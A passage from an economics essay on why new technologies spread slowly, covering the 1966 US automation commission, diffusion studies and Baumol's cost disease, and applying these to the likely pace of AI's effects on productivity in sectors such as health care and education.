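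The chairman, Howard Bowen, was an economist and president of the University of Iowa. Robert Solow was the only other economist among the fourteen members, who included three union leaders, the heads of Texas Instruments and Polaroid, and the civil rights leader Whitney Young. Thomas Watson of IBM joined halfway through, after another member died, and dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The members met for two days a month during 1965. The commission published studies by outside experts, which filled 1,787 pages by the count of The New York Review of Books, but did not endorse their findings.

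### From discovery to widespread use

In its own report, published in February 1966, the commission rejected the view that the United States was close to a "glut of productivity" that would make paid work obsolete. At the postwar growth rate of roughly 3 per cent a year, output per hour doubled in 24 years, compared with 36 years at the earlier rate. People would notice this change within a working life, but the commission did not consider it a revolution. It concluded that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred" and that one was unlikely in the next ten years.

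Past productivity growth could not justify that forecast by itself, because a machine invented in 1964 would not yet have affected it. The commission also needed to know how long inventions take to reach the economy. Frank Lynn studied twenty major innovations for it and calculated these averages:

| Innovations | Years from discovery to recognized commercial potential | Years from there to a product on sale | Total |
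|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| For consumers | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| For industry | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Privately funded | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Federally funded | 12 | 7 | 19 |

Akst describes the change as a fall from 30 years to nine, but those figures cover only the first stage, and firms then needed another five years to develop a product. The acceleration is also less certain than it looks. Firms had begun commercial development of all twenty innovations by 1950, so the postwar average probably comes from only a handful of cases. Each lag depends on which event was counted as the discovery, and choosing an earlier or later one could change it by decades.

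The economist Edwin Mansfield studied how inventions spread after the first firm adopts them. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield 1961) followed twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways, including the diesel locomotive and a high-speed bottle filler. Mansfield told the commission that an invention took about 14 years, on average, to reach its first commercial use. It then took between one and 15 years for half the firms in the industry to adopt it. Unlike Lynn, he found only a slight and unclear tendency for newer innovations to spread faster.

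Mansfield's model treats the spread of a technique rather like the spread of an infection. If *m* is the share of firms that use it, then

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\varphi\,m\,(1-m)$$

where φ (phi) measures the speed of imitation. Adoption starts slowly because few firms have any experience that others can learn from. It is fastest when half the firms have adopted the technique, and slows again as fewer firms remain. Mansfield expected φ to be higher for more profitable techniques and lower for those that need a large investment. Suppose 1 per cent of firms use a technique at the start. If φ is 0.92, half of them use it after five years and 90 per cent after a little over seven. If φ is 0.31, the same two stages take about 15 and 22 years.

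The commission concluded from the two studies that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Most discoveries that would matter by 1976 therefore had to be in commercial development already in 1966, where people could identify them. This was the best-supported part of the forecast, since only an invention that went from laboratory to widespread use in under ten years could refute it. The microprocessor, probably the most important invention of the period, spread too slowly to do so. It went on sale in 1971, and five years later it was running pocket calculators and a few hobbyists' computers, far too few to affect national output.

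### Old machines and old arrangements

Two works published in 1960 explain part of the delay. In "Investment and Technical Progress", Solow assumed that new technology works only through new equipment, so inventing a better lathe does not improve the lathes a shop already owns. In *Productivity and Technical Change*, the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter argued that a firm deciding when to scrap an old machine should compare the cost of running it with the full cost of buying and running a new one, because the old machine is already paid for.

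Suppose an old machine needs $20 of labour for each pump housing. A new one needs $12 of labour plus $10 to cover its purchase, for a total of $22. The shop will keep the old machine until it wears out, even though the new one uses less labour. It will scrap the old one early if the purchase cost falls below $8 per housing or if wages rise by more than 25 per cent. High wages and cheap capital therefore speed up the spread of new technology.

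A simple formula shows what this does to a whole economy. If firms replace a fraction δ (delta) of their machines each year with the newest model, average productivity is

$$A_t=(1-\delta)\,A_{t-1}+\delta\,B_t$$

where *A* is the productivity of the average machine and *B* that of the newest. Suppose firms replace a tenth of their machines each year and the newest model improves by 2.5 per cent a year. The average machine is then 82 per cent as productive as the newest. If the newest model starts improving by 25 per cent a year instead, the average machine improves by about 5 per cent in the first year, 16 per cent in the fifth and 23 per cent in the tenth. Slow replacement would delay explosive growth by several years in this example, but it would not prevent it.

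The commission also described several causes of delay besides equipment, though it had no general theory of them. Companies, unions, schools and government agencies develop an interest in existing arrangements and resist changes that threaten them. Local building codes excluded new construction methods, so the commission proposed a national model code and help for any building crafts that the new methods destroyed. It also wanted employers who cut jobs to do so, wherever possible, by not replacing people who left. This avoids layoffs but is slow. If 5 per cent of the staff leave each year, a firm needs more than 13 years to halve its workforce.

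The commission did not think a shortage of education was a strict limit on automation. Japan and Western Europe ran advanced industries with workers who had less schooling than Americans, which suggested that engineers could design automation to suit the people available.

Factories that switched from steam to electricity show why reorganizing can take longer than buying the equipment. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors drove only about 5 per cent of American factory machinery in 1899 and about half of it two decades later. At first, many manufacturers connected one large motor to the shafts and belts they had built for a steam engine. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

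### Jobs and total demand

The commission sided with the expansionists, who blamed unemployment on weak demand. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." Like Seligman and Bell, it compared the growth of output with the growth of productivity and the labour force. Output grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960, and the commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points would have kept unemployment from rising. Growth after 1960 averaged slightly more than 4.5 per cent, and unemployment fell. The commission therefore attributed the earlier unemployment to "passive public policy".

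Critics of this view doubted that growth would help workers displaced by machines. Before the commission reported, Ben Seligman had written in Commentary that even growth of 6 per cent had brought no new jobs to the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The commission's figures contradicted him. During 1965, unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less, while among college graduates it barely moved, from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front and must reach further back when demand rises.

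The commission recommended 500,000 public service jobs and a guaranteed minimum family income for people still at the back of the line for jobs. These proposals resembled those in the Triple Revolution memorandum, though the commission rejected the memorandum's account of automation's effects. Commission members disagreed about the report's tone. The three union leaders thought it lacked urgency, while Philip Sporn, an electricity executive, complained that it gave technology too little credit.

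Wassily Leontief, reviewing the report in The New York Review of Books, complained that the commission avoided the term "technological unemployment", though its report uses it when mentioning earlier public debates. He imagined a commission on horses in 1907, when cars were appearing but tractors were not. Its staff would have noted that horses had always found work and might well have forecast more jobs for them on farms. Leontief was right that a long record of steady employment is little guide to what happens when a machine can do a worker's whole job. But his example supports the commission on timing, because American farmers and carriers took decades to replace their horses.

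Leontief also asked how the government could raise spending without simply raising wages and prices, a question the commission had left out. This became the main problem of the next decade. Government statisticians had projected 88.7 million jobs for 1975, assuming that policy would hold unemployment at 3 per cent. About 86 million Americans had jobs that year, but unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation about 9 per cent, so more spending was no longer an easy remedy for unemployment.

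### The computer's long delay

The commission expected output per hour in the whole economy to grow at about 2.8 per cent a year for the next decade, and perhaps somewhat faster in the longer run. Instead, American productivity growth fell after 1973 to roughly half its earlier rate and stayed low for two decades. No one could have predicted this slowdown from Lynn's and Mansfield's studies, because they show how long new inventions take to raise output, not when the gains from older ones will run out.

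Still, the commission was closer to the truth than the people it had set out to answer. Donald Michael had warned in the early 1960s that computers would soon threaten clerks, professionals and managers. A study published by the Government of Canada (1979) found that the changes he expected within a short period would take much longer, and it counted the commission among the "business as usual school" that prevailed over him. In 1987 a National Academies panel likewise concluded, in *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy*, that people usually feel the effects of new technology gradually, and that organizations and institutions strongly influence those effects.

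If anything, the commission underestimated how long computers would take to have a large effect. American companies began buying them in the early 1950s. In 1987 Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth recovered only in the mid-1990s, and economists attributed much of the recovery to computers. The commission had allowed five years between first commercial use and a large effect, but computers took more than forty.

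Slow adoption accounts for only part of those forty years. The computers of 1955 could do little besides calculation and record-keeping, and they cost so much that few firms could use one. Engineers needed much of that time to make computers more capable and cheaper. A technology that was already capable when it reached the market might have a large effect much sooner.

### Wide use and deep use

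AI has spread faster than the computer did. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in a survey that 39 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. By their comparison, the personal computer had reached about 20 per cent of people after three years, and the internet had reached about the same share after two.

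Research from the 1960s suggests some reasons. Lynn found that consumer innovations reached the market much sooner than industrial ones, and Mansfield's model predicts rapid adoption when the required investment is small. Someone with a phone can start using AI without buying anything. The delay that Solow and Salter described hardly affects users either, because when an AI company replaces its model with a better one, millions of subscribers can use it the same day. But the company needs data centres, and robots will have to spread one machine at a time.

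These survey figures count everyone who uses AI, however little. Mansfield's data have the same limitation, since he counted a railway as an adopter from the year it introduced its first diesel locomotive. Diesel and steam locomotives then ran side by side for at least 30 years. Bick and his colleagues also estimated that AI was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

Amdahl's formula shows why the second measure matters more for output. There, *p* is the share of working time that a machine speeds up. For AI,

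$$p=u\times h$$

where *u* is the share of workers who use it and *h* is the share of their hours in which they do, assuming that users work the same hours as everyone else.

| Workers who use AI | Share of their hours | *p* | Largest possible gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last column is for the case where AI does its part of the work instantly. Even then, getting every worker to use AI a little would raise output per hour by only 5 per cent, while getting the existing users to rely on it for half their work would raise it by 25 per cent. The second change is usually harder, because a company may have to change who does what, who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes.

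The Federal Reserve staff study by Carollo and colleagues, mostly completed in June 2026, found results consistent with wide but shallow use. Adoption was growing rapidly, but the effects on employment were small and mixed, with some evidence of an impact on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. American productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predated the spread of generative AI. Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting effects on productivity. They class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to many related inventions, and conclude that most of the transition probably lies ahead.

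The small effects so far are weak evidence about how large the eventual ones will be, because only three and a half years have passed since the release of ChatGPT. That is less than the five years the commission allowed and a small fraction of the time computers took. The small effects are better evidence against forecasts that a capable model will transform the economy within a year or two of its release.

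### Changing the institutions

Many firms will use AI deeply only after they reorganize, and some will also need regulators to change the rules. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organization to study such bottlenecks, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the pace of technical progress will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that in fields where errors endanger people, AI use lags decades behind invention.

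In the newer essay, Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They accept that trials are a bottleneck but object to ending the discussion there. They want to know whether drug testing could be faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations. The commission took the same practical approach when it proposed a national building code to allow new construction methods.

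How much the trials matter also depends on whether one counts the years each drug takes or the number of drugs that arrive each year. Suppose discovering a drug takes five years and testing it takes seven. If AI made discovery instant, each drug would still take seven years to reach patients. But if AI also found ten times as many good candidates, and hospitals could run ten times as many trials, ten times as many new drugs would arrive each year after the first seven years. The length of trials would delay the benefit, but the number of patients, doctors and hospitals available for testing would limit how many new drugs arrive each year.

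AI could also speed up reorganization in a way that electric motors could not, by writing the software that connects it to a company's records and teaching employees how to use it. Founders can build new companies around AI from the start, much as the owner of a new factory in Salter's theory buys only the latest machines. The pace would then depend on how quickly these companies take customers from older ones. An online shop or a software firm can lose its customers within a year or two. Hospitals and electricity companies face few new competitors, partly because they need licences and expensive buildings, so they could keep their old arrangements much longer.

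## William Baumol in 1967: the sectors that do not speed up

A hospital may be slow only because it has not yet adopted existing machines, but William Baumol, an economist at Princeton, argued that some work stays slow even after everyone has the best machines. He developed the idea with William Bowen in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), a study of orchestras and theatres for the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation. Musicians' pay had to keep roughly in step with pay in other jobs, but a concert still took as many players and as much time as before. Each performance therefore became more expensive relative to other goods, however well the orchestra managed its money.

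A year later, *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol 1967) extended the argument to schools, hospitals, police forces and shops. Its subtitle was "The Anatomy of Urban Crisis", and Baumol mainly wanted to explain why American cities kept running short of money. The equations that economists now apply to AI take up about two pages of the paper.

### When labour is the product

Baumol divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour rises steadily, and a stagnant one, where it rises only now and then. He insisted that an activity's sector depends on what people use labour for, not on accidents of history. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. In other activities, "for all practical purposes the labor is itself the end product." A half-hour horn quintet takes two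 and a half person-hours to perform, and critics and audiences would not welcome an attempt to reduce that.

Teaching was his other main example. People judge a school partly by its class sizes, which affect how much of a teacher's time each pupil gets. Parents worry when a primary class reaches 50, and even colleges are uneasy about lectures to 2,000 students. Teaching machines and closed-circuit television had not changed this. Baumol also put medicine, policing, social work, restaurants and retailing in the stagnant sector.

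Baumol described the difference between sectors as one of degree. Jet aircraft had made a lecturer who flew from New York to California more productive. Broadcasting had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity, though it had not made live musicians any faster.

### Lessons and pumps

In the model, labour is the only cost. The stagnant sector produces *Y*₁ and the progressive sector produces *Y*₂:

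$$Y_1=a\,L_1,\qquad Y_2=b\,L_2\,e^{rt}$$

Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the workers in each sector, *a* and *b* are constants, and *t* is time in years. Output per worker stays at *a* in the stagnant sector and grows at the rate *r* in the progressive one. Workers can change jobs, so both sectors pay the same wage, which rises with productivity in the progressive sector:

$$W_t=W\,e^{rt}$$

In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, 50 teach and 50 make pumps. At the start, each teacher gives 1,000 lessons a year and each pump maker makes 1,000 pumps. The number of lessons per teacher never rises, but output per pump maker grows by 3 per cent a year. Baumol proved four propositions about an economy like this.

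**Proposition 1: the cost of the stagnant sector's output rises without limit.** Dividing wages by output gives the cost of one unit in each sector:

$$C_1=\frac{W\,e^{rt}}{a},\qquad C_2=\frac{W}{b}$$

A pump always costs the same because the factory's productivity rises as fast as its wages. The school has to match those wages without any gain in productivity, so lessons become more expensive even though nobody at the school has become less efficient. A lesson costs as much as one pump at the start, about 4.5 pumps after 50 years and 20 after 100.

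**Proposition 2: the stagnant sector's output tends to shrink relative to the rest, unless people are very reluctant to give it up.** Suppose the townspeople always spend half their income on lessons and half on pumps. Half of them then keep teaching. After 50 years the town still gets 50,000 lessons a year, but its yearly output of pumps has risen from 50,000 to about 224,000. If people react more strongly to price, the number of lessons falls. Baumol's extreme case was the stately home, which had become so expensive to run that even wealthy buyers were losing interest.

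**Proposition 3: if the two outputs keep a fixed ratio, nearly all workers end up in the stagnant sector.** The ratio might hold because the government subsidizes lessons, or because people want more of them as they get richer. Keeping *Y*₁/*Y*₂ fixed means keeping *L*₁/(*L*₂*e*^(*rt*)) equal to its starting value, *K*, which is the initial ratio of stagnant to progressive workers. With a total workforce of *L*, this gives

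$$L_1=\frac{L\,K\,e^{rt}}{1+K\,e^{rt}},\qquad L_2=\frac{L}{1+K\,e^{rt}}$$

**Proposition 4: if the two outputs keep a fixed ratio, growth slows towards zero.** Total output then grows at the same rate as the output of pumps. That rate is *r* multiplied by the share of workers who still make pumps:

$$\text{growth rate}=\frac{r}{1+K\,e^{rt}}$$

In the town, *K* is 1 and *r* is 3 per cent.

| Year | Teachers | Lessons a year (and pumps) | Growth | Cost of a lesson, in pumps |
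|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50,000 | 1.5% | 1 |
| 25 | 68 | 68,000 | 0.96% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 82 | 82,000 | 0.55% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 95 | 95,000 | 0.14% | 20 |

Output can never double, because even if everyone taught, the town would get only 100,000 lessons. In general, total output can rise to at most (1 + *K*)/*K* times its starting level. This is the ceiling in Amdahl's formula, 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of workers who start in the progressive sector. The two formulas agree at every date if Amdahl's machine becomes *e*^(*rt*) times faster.

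Raising *r* does not raise the ceiling. If AI increased productivity growth in pump making from 3 to 30 per cent a year, the town would pass through the stages in the table in a tenth of the time. Growth would start at 15 per cent and fall to 1.4 per cent after ten years, when the town would produce a little under twice its original output.

Rising costs do not make the town poorer. After 100 years its people have nearly twice as many lessons and twice as many pumps as they started with, even though each lesson now means giving up twenty times as many pumps.

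### What people go on buying

Growth fades to nothing only if people keep buying lessons in proportion to pumps, a condition that writers who cite Baumol often leave out. How far they do so depends on ε (epsilon), the elasticity of substitution between the two products in people's spending. The ratio of teachers to pump makers after *t* years is then

$$\frac{L_1}{L_2}=K\,e^{(1-\epsilon)rt}$$

Baumol worked out the cases where ε is zero (Propositions 3 and 4) and one (his example for Proposition 2). The table adds a case where people switch more readily. The table weights each product's growth by its share of spending, much as national accounts do.

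| Elasticity (ε) | Workers who teach after 50 years | Growth after 50 years | Workers who teach after 100 years | Growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.55% | 95% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.5% | 5% | 2.9% |

With an elasticity of one, the town grows by 1.5 per cent a year for ever, although half its workers never become more productive. If *r* were 30 per cent, that rate would be 15 per cent. With an elasticity of two, teaching shrinks until it is a luxury, and growth speeds up. So a sector that never improves stops explosive growth only if people also keep moving their spending towards it as it becomes more expensive.

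They may do so even if they dislike the higher prices. Baumol thought demand for retailing and higher education rose strongly with income, and he noted that families kept paying higher college fees because attractive jobs increasingly required a degree. People can more easily do without fine handmade furniture and made-to-measure clothes. He wrote that these had already become luxuries, and he thought haute cuisine restaurants might follow.

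### American industries from 1948 to 2001

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, compared productivity growth in American industries between 1948 and 2001 with changes in their prices, output and employment. Prices behaved almost exactly as Proposition 1 implies. Where an industry's productivity grew one percentage point more slowly, its prices rose almost one point faster. The real output of stagnant industries fell relative to the rest, but their share of total spending rose. By the end of the period, this shift had lowered overall productivity growth by a little over half a percentage point a year.

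Rising prices, falling relative output and a rising share of spending fit an elasticity between zero and one. Americans bought relatively less of what had become expensive, but still spent a larger share of their budgets on it. This is a moderate version of what Baumol feared. The half-point figure can't be used to predict the effect of AI, because the drag depends on the gap between the sectors' growth rates. If AI widened that gap tenfold, spending would also shift much faster.

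Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, also find that the move into slowly improving services was an important contributor to the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth. But they expect the effect to weaken. In their model, fitted to the American economy, broad groups of services are substitutes for one another, so people can move their spending to services that improve faster, and the slowest services never take over production.

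Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural Change in a Multisector Model of Growth*, dispute the slowdown itself. Baumol had left out capital to keep the mathematics simple. When they include it, the economy can grow at a steady rate while workers move into services. Part of the reason is that service workers use machines that the progressive sector makes ever more cheaply. If capital earns a third of income in both sectors and output per worker in manufacturing grows by 3 per cent a year, output per worker in services can grow by 1 per cent a year without any invention in services. The other part is that they measure total output in manufactured goods. The town's output, measured in pumps, also grows by 3 per cent a year for ever because each lesson is worth more and more pumps, even though its people never get twice as many lessons.

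Statistics on services are also poor. According to *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement* (2025), total factor productivity in education, and in health and social work, fell substantially in Britain and Finland between 1995 and 2020. But those figures measure output by its cost. If a school taught twice as well on the same budget, the figures would show no improvement. Schools and hospitals may therefore be less stagnant than they look, although nobody knows by how much.

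### Services that firms buy

Baumol's examples were mostly services that people buy for themselves. Nicholas Oulton, then at the Bank of England, pointed out that the fastest-growing services were ones that firms buy, such as finance, consulting and advertising. In *Must the growth rate decline?* (2001), he showed that moving workers into such services can raise growth, even if productivity in those services rises slowly.

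Suppose pump factories buy design work from engineering firms, and nobody wants designs for their own sake. Total factor productivity grows by 3 per cent a year in the factories and 1 per cent in the engineering firms. Oulton's formula for the growth of overall productivity is

$$q=q_2+r_1\,q_1$$

where *q*₂ is productivity growth in the factories, *q*₁ is productivity growth in the engineering firms, and *r*₁ is the share of workers who do design. With 20 per cent of workers in design, overall productivity grows by 3.2 per cent a year. With 60 per cent, it grows by 3.6 per cent. The factories' 3 per cent applies to the whole pump, including the design that went into it, so a worker who moves into design still benefits from it and adds the 1 per cent as well. Baumol accepted the correction in an interview with the economist Alan Krueger, saying "He's absolutely right."

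Oulton tested the idea on ten sectors that make up the whole British economy. Between 1973 and 1995, productivity grew by 0.68 per cent a year in finance and business services, against 0.90 per cent in manufacturing. Sales of finance and business services rose from the equivalent of 8 per cent of the economy's final output in 1979 to 20 per cent in 1995. Oulton calculated that this shift raised overall productivity growth by 0.08 percentage points a year, whereas on the usual reading of Baumol it should have lowered growth.

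The result did not hold when Hartwig and Krämer (2017), in *The Growth Disease at 50*, repeated the calculation for the same years with EU KLEMS, a newer database of productivity by industry. They found that the growth of finance and business services had lowered British productivity growth by 0.12 percentage points a year, and that all the shifts between industries together had lowered it by 0.33 points. The result for finance and business services reversed mainly because the newer data show productivity there falling, while Oulton's argument requires it to rise. It is hard to believe that British banks and consultancies became less productive for two decades, and Oulton had already suspected that official figures understate their output. His logic is sound, but the data are too weak to show which way the effect went in practice.

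Hartwig and Krämer also cite a 2007 model by Hiroaki Sasaki in which both firms and households buy services. Growth still declines in the long run, because the services that households buy behave as Baumol described.

Oulton's argument matters for AI because programming, accounting and legal work are largely services for other firms. But it assumes that progress in the pump factory reduces both the factory's own labour and the design work each pump needs. If AI saves only the factory's labour and every pump still needs an hour of human design, the designers limit output as the inspectors did in the machine shop.

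### The person or the result

Labour is itself the product in only some of the services Baumol grouped together, such as a horn quintet, whose audience pays to hear people play. A patient with an infection pays to get well, and the doctor's time is a means to that, like a factory worker's time in making an air conditioner. Baumol put medicine in the stagnant sector because he saw "no substitute for the personal attention of a physician," a judgement about the technology of 1967 that better technology could make false.

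Teaching falls between the two. Pupils and parents mostly want the learning, and small classes are a way to get it. An AI tutor that taught well could give every pupil individual lessons. Baumol made an exception for "a complete revolution in our approach to teaching." But schools also look after children while their parents work, and for that they need adults in the building.

Baumol underestimated productivity growth in at least one service, retailing. He thought self-service and supermarkets had given it a few isolated gains and that its productivity would otherwise stay roughly constant. Output per hour in American wholesale and retail trade grew by about 1.8 per cent a year between 1973 and 1996, according to figures that Oulton collected.

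AI can also loosen the limit without making anyone in the stagnant sector faster. A quintet still takes two and a half hours of musicians' labor to perform, but with recordings, the number of musicians no longer limits how much music people hear. If pupils learn nearly as well from software as from a teacher, demand for teachers' time becomes more sensitive to its price. In the model, this raises ε and moves the economy away from the case where growth falls toward zero.

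### Hospitals, schools and care homes

American health care still looked like Baumol's stagnant sector in 2026, when Diaz published *Healthcare productivity has stalled for 25 years. Can AI fix it?* *The physician work-pay gap widens*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that labour makes up 84 per cent of physician practices' costs and that output per doctor or other provider has risen by 7 per cent since 2023. That output is the amount of work providers do, not the improvement in their patients' health. The consultancy that collected the data attributes part of the pressure on practices to people working more, so output per hour may have risen by less.

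In KFF's *Health Care's AI Disruption, Ready or Not* (2026), the investor Eric Larsen argues that AI will disrupt health care more than any other American industry, because AI substitutes for labour and health care uses more labour than any other sector. Baumol, by contrast, took heavy use of labour as a sign that machines could not help.

So far, AI has mostly changed the administrative side of health care, which patients do not want for its own sake. Bessemer Venture Partners and Bain & Company, which both have a commercial interest in the results, surveyed 226 executives at hospitals, insurers and drug companies. TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts* (2026) reports that 67 per cent used AI agents for billing and payment and 49 per cent for front-office work, but only 4 per cent for clinical work. The organizations expected to cut their staff by an average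 of 8 to 13 per cent. If a hospital cut a tenth of its staff and treated as many patients as before, output per worker would rise by 11 per cent. That would be a large gain for a sector where output per worker has been flat for 25 years, but hospitals can make it only once, because there are only so many administrative jobs to cut.

Evidence from medical staff is mixed. Philips, which makes medical equipment, surveyed over 2,000 health professionals in ten countries between February and April 2026 (*AI in practice*, 2026). Philips reports that 71 per cent said AI had improved their workflow and 46 per cent said it saved them time, on average three hours a week (*AI is working in healthcare. Now let's scale it*, 2026). Averaged over everyone surveyed, the time saved is about 3.5 per cent of a 40-hour week. But American health workers use AI less at work than people in other occupations, according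 to a March 2026 Census Bureau survey described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026).

Medicine can also save labour by keeping people healthy. The economists David Cutler and Lev Klarnet found that the United States spent about $1 trillion less on health care in 2024 than forecasters had expected in 2010, or roughly a sixth less. Oikonomikos Tachydromos's *Γήρανση του πληθυσμού* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in The Economist, links such findings to evidence that old people now stay well for longer. A drug that prevents a stroke removes the need for months of nursing, even though nursing itself has not become faster. AI could save a great deal of labour this way by helping to discover drugs, but it could also increase the need for care if people survived heart disease and cancer and then developed dementia.

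Experiments on AI tutoring have had mixed results. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard reported in 2025 that physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor, in less time, than in a well-taught class. In the same year Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than pupils who had practised without AI when both groups later took an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Both experiments were short and took place in courses that still had teachers, so they are better evidence on whether software can teach than on whether schools could manage with fewer staff.

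Caring for small children and frail old people fits Baumol's description best. *Capitalism doesn’t care. Care as an economics of shortage* (2025) applies the model to this work and explains why hiring more carers raises costs instead of lowering them. Carers need their hands and legs, which Herbert Simon expected machines to match last. Many of the people they look after also want company, and some may not accept it from a machine. But a capable robot could do the lifting, washing and night watch, because people mainly want the result of those tasks.

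### How much has to stay slow

*From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), a column by an Oxford economist, uses the slow-sector argument against forecasts of an AI boom. It argues that AI will do little for productivity in care, construction, hospitality and personal services. AI could help manufacturing, law and banking, but these make up only about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 per cent. Even that assumes people want twice as much of what these sectors produce. If people wanted the same mix of products as now, some workers would have to move to other sectors, and output would rise by 11 per cent. But the small total depends mainly on the assumption that AI leaves the other four-fifths of the economy almost untouched, for which the column gives little evidence.

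The result depends heavily on the share of work that stays slow. Suppose AI makes productivity in all other work grow by 25 per cent a year, and people keep buying all products in the same proportions, which is Baumol's worst case.

| Share of workers in the stagnant sector at the start | Growth at the start | Years until growth falls below 5% | Output by then | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
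| 50% | 12.5% | 5.5 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 22.5% | 14 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 24.8% | 24 | 80 times | 100 times |

Health care is 18.3 per cent of the American economy. If it were the only stagnant sector and employed the same share of workers, total output could grow to at most about 5.5 times today's level. At that point each American would also be buying 5.5 times as much health care, which seems far more than most people could use. If they wanted only twice as much, output of everything else could keep growing.

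New demand for human work could enlarge the stagnant sector again. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle predicts that AI will become cheap and take a shrinking share of the economy, while value moves to human relationships and perhaps to things people make by hand. Coyle notes that electricity is now about 2 per cent of British output and printing 0.5 per cent, though both transformed the economy. If a sector with 2 per cent of spending raises its productivity by 25 per cent a year, it adds only half a percentage point to yearly growth. But electricity also raised productivity in the factories and homes that used it, so the size of the electricity industry is a poor measure of electricity's effect on growth. AI's effect likewise depends on the share of spending that goes to all the products it makes cheaper to produce.

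If people do come to pay for work because a human did it, Baumol's original definition of the stagnant sector will describe the economy better than it did in 1967. Automating such work would destroy what the customer is paying for. But people would have chosen this limit, and they would have reached it only after AI had made most other things cheap.

Governments would come under strain earlier, because they pay for much of the teaching and care. In Baumol's town, if taxes paid for all the lessons, they would take 50 per cent of income at the start and 82 per cent after 50 years, although everyone could buy more pumps with what was left. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI. In its model, automation raises wages and therefore the cost of public services, unless machines' advantage over people is sufficiently larger in public services than in the private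 economy. Baumol wrote of rising city budgets that "there is nothing that can be done to stop it" and wanted the federal government to help pay. A country where AI sped up everything except schools and hospitals could afford that help more easily than the America of 1967, but its voters would have to accept much higher taxes.

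## Nathan Rosenberg in 1969: bottlenecks as a guide to invention

Baumol took the slow sector's technology more or less as given, but in his town a lesson eventually costs as much as twenty pumps, so anyone who found a cheaper way to teach could make a fortune. Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969) that a bottleneck often attracts the people who remove it. He ended the paper by proposing a "bottleneck analysis" of invention.

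### Why inventors work where they do

John Hicks argued in 1932 that when labour becomes expensive relative to capital, firms look for inventions that save labour. By the 1960s W. E. G. Salter and others had objected that a firm wants to cut its total costs, whether the saving comes from labour or capital. Rosenberg agreed that firms invent for profit, but thought this motive too general to explain why they invent one thing and not another. A firm could cut costs in many places and cannot explore them all. In his account, engineers start from the plant they already have and work on whatever limits it most.

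The machine shop shows how strong this incentive can become. When cutting a pump housing takes nine hours and inspecting it takes one, halving the inspection time raises output per hour by about 5 per cent. Once a machine cuts the housing instantly, halving the inspection time doubles output, so a faster way to inspect is worth far more even though inspection itself has not changed.

In the early 1890s, for example, bicycle makers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a forming tool, which worked faster than their drills could bore the inside. To speed up the drilling, they adopted a type of drill that gunmakers already used for barrels. It had a channel for oil, which cooled the cutting edge and cleared away the metal chips.

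### Faster steel, heavier lathes

Rosenberg's most detailed example is machine tools. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick W. Taylor and his associates showed cutting tools made of a new steel alloy. It stayed hard up to about 1,100°F, while older tool steels began to soften above about 350°F. A lathe fitted with the new tools could make heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous limit of about 20.

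Existing lathes could not run that fast or withstand the strain. Manufacturers took about ten years to remove this bottleneck, redesigning nearly the whole machine with heavier beds, stronger feed mechanisms and wider drive belts. They also went further than the new steel required. To control the higher speeds, they replaced a crude system of pulleys with gears that the operator changed by moving a lever, which made the machines useful for many other jobs.

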